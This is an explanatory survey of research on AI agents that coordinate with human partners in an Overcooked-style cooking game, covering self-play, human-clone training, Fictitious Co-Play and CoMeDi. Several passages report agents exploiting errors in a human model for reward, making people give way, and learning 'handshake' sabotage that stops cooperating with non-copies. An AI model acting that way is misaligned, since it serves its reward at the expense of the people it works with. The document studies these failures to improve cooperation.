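# Learning to cooperate with or manipulate human partners in Overcooked-style games

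## The cooking game and the terms used to study it

*Overcooked* is a 2016 video game by Ghost Town Games in which players control chefs who cook and serve dishes together in a shared kitchen. Since 2019, artificial intelligence researchers have used a simplified version to study how computer agents work with people. The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns over many games to favour the actions that earn more. Most early work tried to train agents to work well with a human partner they had never met. From 2023 on, some researchers also trained agents to change what the partner does. This can help a pair get out of a poor routine, but agents that learn this way can also override, exploit or manipulate a person.

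Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of the game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* because they found no existing environment in which coordination was the main difficulty. They published the code, and McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) describe many later reimplementations and extensions in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*.

### Rules of the kitchen

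The kitchen is a small grid. Two cooks walk on its floor tiles, and the remaining tiles hold counters, pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and a serving area. At each discrete time step, both cooks act at once, each choosing one of six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, or "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile the cook is facing. The cook can use it to take an onion from an onion dispenser, drop a held onion into a pot, or put the onion down on an empty counter.

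To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, whoever did the work. The dispensers never run out, but a cook can carry only one object at a time, so a single soup takes nine uses of "interact" and a lot of walking. Carroll and colleagues ran each episode for 400 steps and counted the points.

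Both players see the whole kitchen at all times. They cannot talk, so each cook can learn about the other's plans only by watching where they walk and what they put down. Later versions allow more recipes. In the current software package, *Overcooked-AI*, a soup can have up to three ingredients, and some kitchens stock tomatoes as well as onions.

### The five standard layouts

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, and most later studies use some or all of them. Cramped Room is one small open space with a single pot. Either cook can do every job, and the difficulty is keeping the pot busy without bumping into each other. Collisions matter more in Coordination Ring, where the floor is a narrow loop and the cooks have to travel between opposite corners. If one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they meet head-on and neither can pass. According to *Distilling LLM Reasoning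 into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), efficient play usually requires compatible directions of travel and the use of both pots.

The other three kitchens depend more on how the cooks divide the work. In Asymmetric Advantages the cooks stand in separate areas, and each can make soup without the other, as *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for evaluating such agents, notes. But one cook is closer to the onions and the other is closer to the serving area, so the pair earns more if each specialises. In Forced Coordination a barrier splits the kitchen and neither side has everything a soup requires, so the cooks must pass items across. They cannot collide, but the pair can't keep scoring if one cook stops passing items.

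Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a long central table. A cook can carry each onion all the way round to the pots alone, or put the onions on the table for a partner on the far side to pick up and cook. Using the table is quicker but riskier, because the team earns nothing from the onions if the partner ignores them.

### The game as mathematics

Researchers model the cooking game as a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states (where everyone and everything is), a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the next state, and a reward function $R$ that both players share. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions. A player's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in every state.

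The return of a pair of policies is the reward they can expect to collect together. For an agent with policy $\pi_A$ and a human with policy $\pi_H$, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, write it as

$$J(\pi_A, \pi_H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^{A}, a_t^{H})\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t^{A}$ and $a_t^{H}$ are the two players' actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Carroll and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a soup delivered 100 steps from now is worth about 7 of its 20 points. Researchers usually report scores as plain sums of rewards, without the discount.

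The formula takes two policies, but the designer controls only $\pi_A$. A good $\pi_A$ scores well on average over the human policies it might be paired with. Nobody knows the distribution of those human policies, and the methods in this field differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

Programs trained only against other programs have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why that success need not carry over to a cooking game played with a human partner. In both games, the agent moves first and the human second, each going either left or right.

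In the competitive game, the human tries to minimize the agent's payoff. The agent assumes the human will play perfectly, calculates that going right will earn it 3, and goes right. The human then makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent again assumes the human will play perfectly, and it goes left because that would let them both get 8. The human then takes the wrong branch, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

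The difference does not depend on these particular numbers. Let $u(a,h)$ be the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the human answers $h$. Against an opponent, the agent plans for $\max_a \min_h u(a,h)$, and a human who departs from the best reply can only raise that payoff. With a partner, it plans for $\max_a \max_h u(a,h)$, and departures can only lower it. If the human errs with probability $p$, going left in the shared game is worth $8 - 7p$ on average, or 4.5 when the human errs half the time. An agent with a decent estimate of $p$ can weigh that against the right branch, while an agent that assumes $p$ is zero values going left at 8 however often the human errs.

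The same thing can happen in Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Asymmetric Advantages when one soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The human is better placed to bring the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but the human seems about to fetch a dish. An agent that assumes its partner acts optimally will expect the human to turn back for the onion, and will keep walking towards its own dish dispenser. Both then fetch dishes for the same soup, and the second pot still lacks its onion.

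### Conventions, self-play and cross-play

A pair can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. Often a task has several good solutions that each work only if both partners follow the same one, such as driving on the left or driving on the right. Each of these solutions is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. Clockwise travel in Coordination Ring could be a convention, as could "I put onions on the table and you cook them" in Counter Circuit.

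Self-play is the training method that most readily produces conventions. The agent practises with copies of itself, and the algorithm searches for the pair of policies with the highest $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Since both policies change together, they can settle on any workable arrangement, however arbitrary. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to show why this is a problem with new partners. Two players who cannot communicate each pull a lever, and they earn a point if they pull the same one. Partners who trained together agree on a lever and earn the point every time, while strangers who pick at random earn 0.1 on average. Suppose that matching on one of the levers is now worth only 0.9. Self-play still settles on one of the other nine, because 1 is more than 0.9. Two strangers who choose among those nine match only one time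 in nine, for an average of 0.11, whereas they would earn 0.9 if both pulled the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for working well with a partner never met in training, without further training. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. In an example from *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), robots learn through self-play to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

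*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) measured how severe this problem is in the five kitchens by training ten agents per layout in self-play, then pairing every agent with every other.

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 |
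| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 |

Gessler and colleagues argue that most of the gap in the last column comes from the agents' limited experience rather than from clashing conventions. An agent that has only played with itself has seen few of the situations that can arise in a kitchen, and it may freeze when an unfamiliar partner leaves a dish in an unusual place. To test this, they trained new agents that still played only with their own copies but began each episode from a state collected in games between different agents. The new agents had no chance to agree on conventions with each other, yet the cross-play score rose to 198 in Coordination Ring, 193 in Forced Coordination and 140 in Counter Circuit. The explanation fits Forced Coordination best, where the gap shrank to 8 points. In Coordination Ring a gap of 71 remained, so conventions may still matter there.

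Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no human participants. If agents trained with the same method cannot work with each other, they are unlikely to work with a human. But success with each other does not show that they will work with a human, who has not been through any version of their training.

### Stand-ins for people

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model of a person instead. They commonly build it with behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning that copies the actions recorded in human play. The model receives a description of the kitchen and outputs a probability for each of the six actions, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. A model that takes a person's place in training or testing is called a human proxy.

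Carroll and colleagues recorded games played by pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept between 12 and 17 games per layout. They split the games into two halves and cloned one model from each. One model could serve as a training partner, and they held back the other for testing so that an agent would not be tested with the model it had trained with.

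These proxies imitate people only roughly. Some got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made a model act at random after three steps in the same place. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones played much worse than people do. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the human actions in the recordings are "do nothing", perhaps because the game ran too fast for people to react. The clones also stay fixed, whereas people get used to a partner within a single game. A high score with a proxy is therefore weak evidence about people, especially about how they would change.

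### What the shared score leaves out

Both players receive the same reward, so the agent cannot raise its own score by lowering its partner's. A high score still doesn't guarantee that the agent is good for the person playing with it, because $R$ counts deliveries and a person may care about other things.

Yu and colleagues describe a kitchen that accepts both onion and tomato soup, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. A human player who dislikes onions might make tomato soup anyway. They represent such a player with a second reward function that the agent cannot see. The team's return under $R$ can then rise while the return under the player's own function falls.

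The score also doesn't show how the work is divided, so finding out what the human had to do requires another measure. Ten soups are worth 200 points whether each cook made five or the human made all ten beside an idle agent. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 students for *Who is Helping Whom?* and counted useful handoffs, in which one player's action set up the other's and the object ended up in a finished soup. In Forced Coordination, where nobody can work alone, teams with more handoffs scored higher (a correlation of 0.81). In Counter Circuit the correlation was 0.19, so the score there gave little indication of whether the two were working together. Handoffs don't measure fairness, and two cooks who work separately may both be content.

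The score does not measure who adapts to whom. When two cooks meet in a corridor and one steps aside, the score is the same whichever of them gave way. In the 2019 study, some agents would not change their route to the serving area, and people learned to keep clear of it. Researchers try to measure this kind of adaptation with questionnaires. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants rated after every episode whether the agent had adapted to them, acted consistently, seemed human-like, got in their way or frustrated them. Such answers can reveal that an agent is a nuisance, but they are less useful when an agent has changed a person's plans without the person noticing. This matters because the person's awareness is one of the four questions that decide whether influence counts as manipulation. The others are whether training rewards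 the influence, whether the system pursues it systematically, and whether it harms the person.

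## Agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people (2019)

Carroll and colleagues built their version of the kitchen to test two predictions. They expected agents that had only played with other programs to score much worse with a human partner. They also expected an agent to do better if it had practised with a model of human play. They built several kinds of agent, paired each with a program trained to imitate human play, and then had people play with three of the agents.

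### Agents that trained without human data

The simplest agent learned through self-play with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each training cycle, copies of the current policy play 30 games in parallel, producing 12,000 time steps of data. For each action, PPO estimates whether the reward that followed was higher or lower than usual from that state, then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. A large change based on one batch of games can ruin a policy, so PPO discourages large changes. If $r$ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, then with the 2019 settings, pushing $r$ above 1.05 for a good action or below 0.95 for a bad one did not further improve the training objective.

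An untrained agent acts at random and almost never delivers a soup, so at first it gets almost no reward to learn from. The researchers therefore gave small extra rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and lifting the soup out. They steadily reduced these rewards to zero, so by the end of training the agent was rewarded only for deliveries.

The researchers trained a second agent in a population of three, using population-based training. They thought this might prepare it better for strangers because it practised with several partners. In each round, every pair played together, with one agent learning while the other stayed fixed. The method then replaced the weakest agent with a copy of the best and randomly changed some of the copy's training settings, such as how fast it learned. The agents varied only modestly, because all three had the same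 network design and the copying tends to make a population more alike.

The researchers also wrote a planner that did no learning. It computed the best joint routes in advance for every pair of starting points and destinations. During a game, it searched for the best sequence of jobs for both cooks, such as "get an onion" or "serve the dish", looking three deliveries ahead. It carried out only the first step of its own part, observed what the partner did, and planned again. This let it adjust whenever the partner did something unexpected, but each new plan still relied on the partner acting optimally from then on. The search was so slow that the researchers could run it in only two of the five kitchens.

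### Training with a cloned human

For each layout, the researchers made two clones from separate halves of about 16 recorded games. Agents could practise with the first, the training model, while the second, the test model, stood in for a new person. Each recording ran for roughly 1,200 steps, and the researchers had excluded games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone (220 points in Cramped Room, for example).

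The researchers described each state to the clones with 64 numbers they had chosen by hand, including the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the nearest pot with a finished soup. A clone that saw every tile of the kitchen would have had trouble generalising from so few recordings. They trained five clones from each half and picked one of each by hand, making sure the test model scored slightly higher than the training model. They reasoned that a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, so the test model, which stood in for a real person, should be the better player.

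To train an agent with a clone, they treated the clone as part of the kitchen. Let $\hat\pi_H(a^H \mid s)$ be the probability that the training model takes action $a^H$ in state $s$, and let $T$ be the game's own transition rule. The agent then faces a new transition rule in which only its own action is a choice:

$$\hat T(s' \mid s, a^A) = \sum_{a^H} \hat\pi_H(a^H \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^A, a^H)$$

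The clone stays fixed during training, so this is an ordinary one-player problem, and PPO can search for the policy $\pi_A$ with the highest return $J(\pi_A, \hat\pi_H)$. In four of the kitchens, the agent first trained in self-play and then moved gradually to playing only with the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone often let the clone earn the reward alone. The agent didn't need to start with self-play in Forced Coordination, because neither cook can score there without the other. The resulting agent is called the human-trained agent in the rest of this section.

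The researchers added an imitation agent, which was the training model playing the game, and a second planner that used the training model to predict its partner. They also trained a PPO agent with the test model itself. This agent's score served as a reference for how well an agent could do with an exact model of its partner, which no agent could have for a real stranger.

### Results with the simulated person

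The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When the test model controlled the second cook, they struggled to match even the imitation agent, which had never been trained to earn reward. The human-trained agent scored higher than both and came closer to the reference agent's score.

The reference agent is important for interpreting the drop. A self-play agent would score less with the test model even if it cooperated perfectly, because the test model is a weaker cook than another self-play agent. Write $S$ for the self-play agent, $P$ for the test model and $G$ for the reference agent. The total drop splits into two parts:

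$$J(S,S) - J(S,P) = \big[J(S,S) - J(G,P)\big] + \big[J(G,P) - J(S,P)\big]$$

The first bracket is roughly the loss from having a weaker partner. The second is the loss from the self-play agent being poorly suited to that partner, and only this loss counts against self-play. Carroll and colleagues found that the second loss was substantial too.

The split is approximate because PPO does not always find the best policy. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a team that included the test model outscored a pair of self-play agents. The researchers took this as a sign that the test model's role in that kitchen was hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

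Two copies of the original planner scored higher than two self-play agents, but when paired with the test model, the planner scored far below what was possible. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, since the plans were made for a partner that moved efficiently and human play is much slower. A planner that knew the test model exactly did well. A planner that relied completely on the training model did much worse, although that approximate model of people had helped the PPO agent. This planner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The loops occurred because the researchers had made the clones always take their most likely action to keep the search manageable, so a pair that returned to an earlier state would repeat the same moves.

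### Results with 60 people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent, either self-play, population-trained or human-trained. The human-trained agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two.

The researchers tested the overall difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation in average scores between agent types with the variation in scores within each type. The result was $F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$, so a difference this large would be unlikely if all three agents were equally good. In pairwise comparisons, the human-trained agent beat the self-play agent ($p=.01$) and the population-trained agent ($p<.01$). In some layouts, it also scored significantly more with a person than two people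 scored together.

The researchers excluded 41 games from these figures: 15 with the human-trained agent, 15 with the population-trained agent and 11 with the self-play agent. In some, the human did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the participant mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out where it would fail, since participants knew they were playing with an AI. In a second analysis that included the uncooperative players, the overall effect shrank to $F(2,250)=4.10$, and the lead over self-play was no longer statistically significant ($p=.06$). The paper reports $p<.01$ for this overall effect, but that $F$ value corresponds to about .018. The weaker result deserves some weight because people who test an agent's limits are also users.

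Another reason for caution is that the analysis counts games, but each person played several, and a good player will tend to do well in all of them. The study therefore contains less independent evidence than 224 degrees of freedom suggest. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) later had the same problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. When they had people play with an agent to measure its robustness, the players differed so much that the results were hard to interpret without a huge sample.

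The advantage of the human-trained agent was smaller with people than in simulation. The agents in the two comparisons differ slightly, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, but their explanation mostly concerns the clones. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was a good model of people, PPO learned well, and the human-trained agent beat both rivals. In the other Asymmetric Advantages position, PPO learned poorly and the agent left most of the hard work to the clone. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a very poor model of people, so the agent had trained with a partner that behaved quite differently from the people it played with.

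Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each policy predicted the participants' actions. They gave each policy the states from the human-AI games and measured the probability it assigned to the action the person took. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted badly and often assigned high probability to actions the person didn't take, while the clones predicted fairly well. This fits the researchers' account of the scores, in which a self-play agent learns the best reply to a partner like itself, while the human-trained agent learns the best reply to a clone, which is a better model of a person.

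### The routines behind the scores

The researchers watched games with the test model and with people to see what went wrong. They present what follows as speculation and did not count how often each behaviour occurred.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot. This causes no problem in self-play, because the partner is a copy that also uses only the top pot. People use both pots, and the agent would stand waiting for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human had gone to fill the bottom one. The human-trained agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

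In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually worked with only one direction of travel for a given part of the task. A person going the other way would keep colliding with the agent until the person gave way. Justus and Baber (2025) mention the same problem with a self-play agent in the kitchen in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*. Human players were left avoiding collisions when they could have been planning together.

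The human-trained agent was more flexible, but it also made people get out of its way. When it carried onions, it tended to adapt its route to the human's. When it carried a dish to collect a soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a human was standing in the way. Carroll and colleagues describe the agent as able to both lead and follow. It had trained with a clone of people who sometimes stepped aside, so it could earn more reward by walking straight ahead when time was short. The training did not reward it for considering whether the person minded.

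### People adapt, but the clone does not

People learned to work around the agents within a single game. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always carried a finished soup to the right and then down to the serving area, even when a human in the top right corner blocked that route and another was open, so people learned to avoid it. This adaptation probably explains part of the difference between the simulated and human results, because the test model could not learn. It helps rigid agents most, since a partner who learns their habits can raise the score. The human-trained agent had less to gain because people had less to work around.

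The human-trained agent could not make use of this ability to learn because, in the formula for $\hat T$, the clone's action depends only on the current state $s$. If the same collision happens ten times, the clone is as likely to step left the tenth time as the first. A person's next move also depends on what has happened so far, and many people will change direction after two or three collisions.

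An agent that trains with such a clone can influence the clone's next action by changing the kitchen, for example by blocking a corridor or leaving an onion within reach. But it cannot change how the clone will act when the kitchen returns to the same state. During training, the agent therefore gains no later benefit from moving predictably at the start of a game so that its partner can learn the pattern, or from demonstrating a better routine. PPO training does not favor such strategies, even if they would work well with a real person. Carroll and colleagues suggested giving the human model a memory or an explicit account of how people learn.

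### How training exploits errors in the human model

A cloned model is only reliable in situations that resemble the recordings it was trained on. Knott and colleagues point out that its errors also compound, because one odd move can lead to a state the recordings never covered, where the next move is likely to be even odder. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it searches for whatever earns the agent reward, including situations where the clone's errors help the agent earn it.

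Suppose $\pi_H$ is how a real person plays and $\hat\pi_H$ is the clone. The return the agent earns in training can be written as

$$J(\pi_A, \hat\pi_H) = J(\pi_A, \pi_H) + e(\pi_A)$$

where $e(\pi_A)$ is the amount by which the clone makes this particular agent look better than it would be with the person. PPO sees only the left-hand side. It can raise that number by finding a policy that works better with people, or by finding one for which $e$ is large, and it has no way to tell these apart. For example, imagine that nobody in the recordings ever left a dish on a certain counter, and that the clone happens to respond to a dish there by using it to serve a soup. The agent may learn to leave all its dishes on that counter. With a person who ignores them, the routine earns nothing.

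Carroll and colleagues name this as a weakness of their method, though their evidence for it is indirect. The human-trained agent scored lower with the test model than the reference agent did, and they attribute the difference to inaccuracies in the training model. Some of that gap may come from ordinary mismatch between the two models rather than from errors the agent had learned to exploit. The gap also probably understates the problem with real users, because both models were built in the same way from recordings of the same group of players.

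Exploiting a model's errors is different from exploiting a person. A clone has no aims and makes no effort, so no one is harmed during training, but when the agent later plays with a human, the trick fails and both players lose points. An agent exploits a person when it raises its own return at the expense of that person's aims or effort, which can happen even when the model is accurate. If people really do step aside whenever the agent walks straight at them, an agent that has learned to rely on this is predicting them correctly. A more faithful clone would remove the false reward from the dishes on the counter, but it might make the agent better at using people's willingness to yield.

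To correct the clone's errors, the 2019 paper proposes collecting new data during training. People play with the current agent, and the researchers add those games to the recordings, then retrain the clone and then the agent. If the agent has found a counter where the clone behaves strangely, the new games will show what people do there. Another proposal is to build some knowledge of how people plan into the model. Knott and colleagues tried this with a hand-designed model that listed the jobs to be done, chose one, and sometimes paused or made mistakes. Agents trained with this model handled unusual kitchen states better than agents trained with a single clone, but their average reward with held-out human models was nearly the same.

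### Does the partner have to resemble a person?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their main result. Their clone acted more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it would have met a wider range of situations. This variety alone might explain the result, in which case training with a clumsy partner that did not act like a person would have worked just as well.

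They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet the population-trained agent failed in much the same way as the self-play agent. This is weak evidence, because a population of three similar agents provides little variety. The planner's result is stronger evidence. The planner can compute a plan from any state, so unfamiliar states cannot make it fail, yet it still did badly with the test model. In the two kitchens where it ran, a wrong assumption about the partner was enough to cause failure. This does not establish why the PPO agents failed, since they may have had both problems.

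Later experiments support the alternative explanation to some extent. In 2023, Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents with a partner that used no human data. At each step it followed either a copy of the agent's policy or a completely random one:

$$\pi_p = \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_A$$

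With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the resulting agents worked better with unfamiliar AI partners than plain self-play agents did in four of the five kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where an erratic partner can stop the whole team from scoring. In Coordination Ring, scores rose and then fell as $\varepsilon$ increased, peaking at 0.3 with AI partners and at 0.5 with a cloned human. Yan and colleagues also tested their method with 20 people and reported higher scores than for self-play, but that version also predicted the partner's next action, so the gain cannot be attributed to noise alone.

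Gessler and colleagues' cross-play experiments support the same conclusion, although they involved only AI partners. Their agents began each episode from a wider range of states. They also played with the agents from the 2019 project's online demonstration. Even in Cramped Room, all of those agents could stall when a human put dishes on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. The human-trained agent could also stall, so practising with a clone had not prepared it for every state a person might create. If it did better with people in 2019, broad robustness is unlikely to be the only reason.

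To study variety in another way, Knott and colleagues trained agents with human models in four new kitchens and started some of them from states taken from games between people. They then gave each agent small tests of unusual situations with an obvious right answer, such as delivering a soup that somebody had left on a counter or taking over when the partner stopped moving. The varied starts improved the test scores, though no agent passed more than 65% of the tests. The average reward in ordinary play with held-out human models stayed the same or fell.

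The kind of variety in a training partner's behavior may matter as much as the amount. A partner that takes random single steps will rarely walk a whole lap of Coordination Ring in the opposite direction, or decide to fill the second pot and then do it. People do both, and a reasonable clone of them sometimes will too, so a clone may help because it varies in the ways people do. A direct test would be to train one agent with a clone and another with an equally random partner that does not copy people, then pair each agent with human players. Yan and colleagues compared their agents with self-play and population methods, but not with a clone-trained agent.

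Carroll and colleagues also wanted to try training a single agent that could work in any layout. Such an agent could not memorise a routine for one kitchen, and they thought self-play might then lead to habits closer to those of people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* later combined varied kitchens with varied partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) accepted that training with a partner cloned from human recordings can help an agent work with new people, but they used a population of simulated partners instead because human data is expensive to collect.

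## Training with many partners and in many kitchens (2021–2026)

An agent that trains with a single partner learns to fit that partner, whether it is a copy of the agent or a model that imitates human players. Strouse and colleagues instead trained an agent with 96 simulated partners, none built from human recordings. Later researchers looked for better ways to choose the partners, and more recently some have also varied the kitchen. Each of these methods relies on a guess about how real people will play, which only a study with people can check.

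### Fictitious Co-Play

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), a method from Strouse and colleagues, prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners. These partners may follow a different convention, such as walking round Coordination Ring the other way, and they may be better or worse at the game.

In the first stage, the researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each agent starts from a different random seed, which gives its network different initial weights, so the agents can settle on different conventions. The program saves a copy of each agent every 10 million steps, or 100 copies over a full run. The researchers keep three copies of each agent: the finished one, the one whose score came closest to half the final score, and the untrained one, which acts at random. The two weaker copies stand in for people who are still learning the game. They require no extra training, because every run produces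 them anyway.

In the second stage, the 96 partners stop learning and a new agent trains with them. Each game pairs it with a partner drawn at random. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of partners, training looks for the policy $\pi_A$ with the highest average return:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi_A, \pi)$$

If the partners kept learning, they would adapt to the new agent, and the group could drift towards one shared convention. A frozen partner that tends to walk clockwise will still do so after a thousand games, so the new agent can earn more reward only by adapting to the partner. The agent's network also has a memory, so it can use a partner's earlier moves in a game to choose its own later ones.

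Strouse and colleagues trained several versions of the agent to find out which training partners mattered, then counted the soups each version delivered per game with partners it had not trained with.

| Partners used in training | With a cloned human | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies of each agent (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
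| Finished agents only, with four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three copies, with four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

When the agent trained without the weaker copies, its deliveries with the cloned human fell by more than half, even though its 32 fully trained partners could still follow different conventions. Varying the network design recovered some of the loss but added nothing when the weaker copies were included. The number of self-play agents mattered less. The final agent delivered 8.4 soups with the cloned human after training with four self-play agents and 10.8 with 128, barely more than with 32.

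For the human study, the researchers recruited 114 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents and earned ten cents per soup delivered. The researchers compared the FCP agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 that had all learned together, and an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. People delivered more soups with the FCP agent than with any of the others ($p<.001$ in each comparison). Unlike the 2019 analysis, this one allowed for differences in skill between participants.

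After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They preferred FCP to each rival, but its lead over the clone-trained agent was narrow ($p=.047$). They also preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the group of 32 ($p=.003$), although they delivered about as many soups with either.

The recordings of these games suggest why the FCP agent did well. It moved in about 35% of time steps, more than its rivals in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, so it probably got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

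### Choosing partners that differ

Agents trained from different random seeds can still learn the same convention. If most training runs in a kitchen end in clockwise travel, most of the 32 agents will walk clockwise. Zhao, Song and colleagues therefore developed Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP), which gives the agents a bonus for varied behaviour. The method averages the action probabilities of all $n$ agents in a state, $\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)$. The bonus grows with the entropy of this average, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the six actions. The entropy is zero when every agent always goes left, and it rises if half of them go right instead.

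Two agents can act differently in ways that don't affect a partner. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of two teams that divide the cooking in the same way but take different routes. A bonus for varied actions counts these as two strategies, even though a member of one team could join the other without losing any points. Such a bonus can also leave near-duplicates in the set of agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* compared eight MEP agents in Forced Coordination and found that two had almost identical action probabilities (a divergence of 0.005, where 0 means no difference).

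Sarkar and colleagues count two conventions as different only if they are incompatible, meaning that players from one do badly with players from the other. Let $D$ be the set of conventions found so far, and let $p(\pi_n)$ be the probability that a future partner plays a new convention $\pi_n$. They score a set by how well its best-matching member does with each future partner, on average. Adding $\pi_n$ raises that score by at least

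$$p(\pi_n)\Big[J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \max_{\pi^* \in D} J(\pi_n,\pi^*)\Big]$$

The bracket is large when the new convention works well with itself and badly with every convention already in the set. If an existing convention already suits the new player, adding the new one gains little. Nobody can calculate $p(\pi_n)$ during training, so the simplest version of the method ignores it and searches for policies with a large bracket, but this omission causes problems.

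### How a training partner learns sabotage

The second term is small when a policy scores low with partners from older conventions. The policy could learn a new way to divide the work, but it is often easier to play the old way and sabotage the game with any partner that isn't a copy of itself. To do this, it has to recognize its copies. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook who starts by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of the cook picks it up, and the two go on to make soup. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook stops cooperating. The researchers call such a signal a handshake. It barely lowers the self-play score, and it makes an ordinary strategy look incompatible with all the others. People are unlikely to play this way, so $p(\pi_n)$ is close to zero and the new partner is useless for training.

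Their method, CoMeDi, counters this with what they call mixed-play. Up to a random moment in the game, each player's actions come at random from the new convention or an old one. From then on both players follow the new convention, and their rewards count towards training. The new policy therefore has to earn points even in games where the plate was left lying on the counter, and a policy that gives up at the sight of it loses reward. The full objective is

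$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible older convention, $J_M$ is the return from the second part of the mixed games, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each term.

Sarkar and colleagues first tried this in a small game where two players on a line of five positions score by landing on the same spot. An obvious way to sabotage the game is to step off the line, which ends it with a large penalty. With $\beta = 0$, a player stepped off in 16% of the games between conventions. With $\beta = 0.25$, the sabotage disappeared. But with too much mixed-play, at $\beta = 1$, the supposedly new convention played exactly like the old one in 24% of games.

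In Overcooked, CoMeDi generated eight conventions and trained one agent to play well with itself while imitating all eight. Twenty-five people then tested the agent. In Coordination Ring, they scored 3.68 on average with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with a version trained without mixed-play and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25, slightly below the CoMeDi average ($p=.045$).

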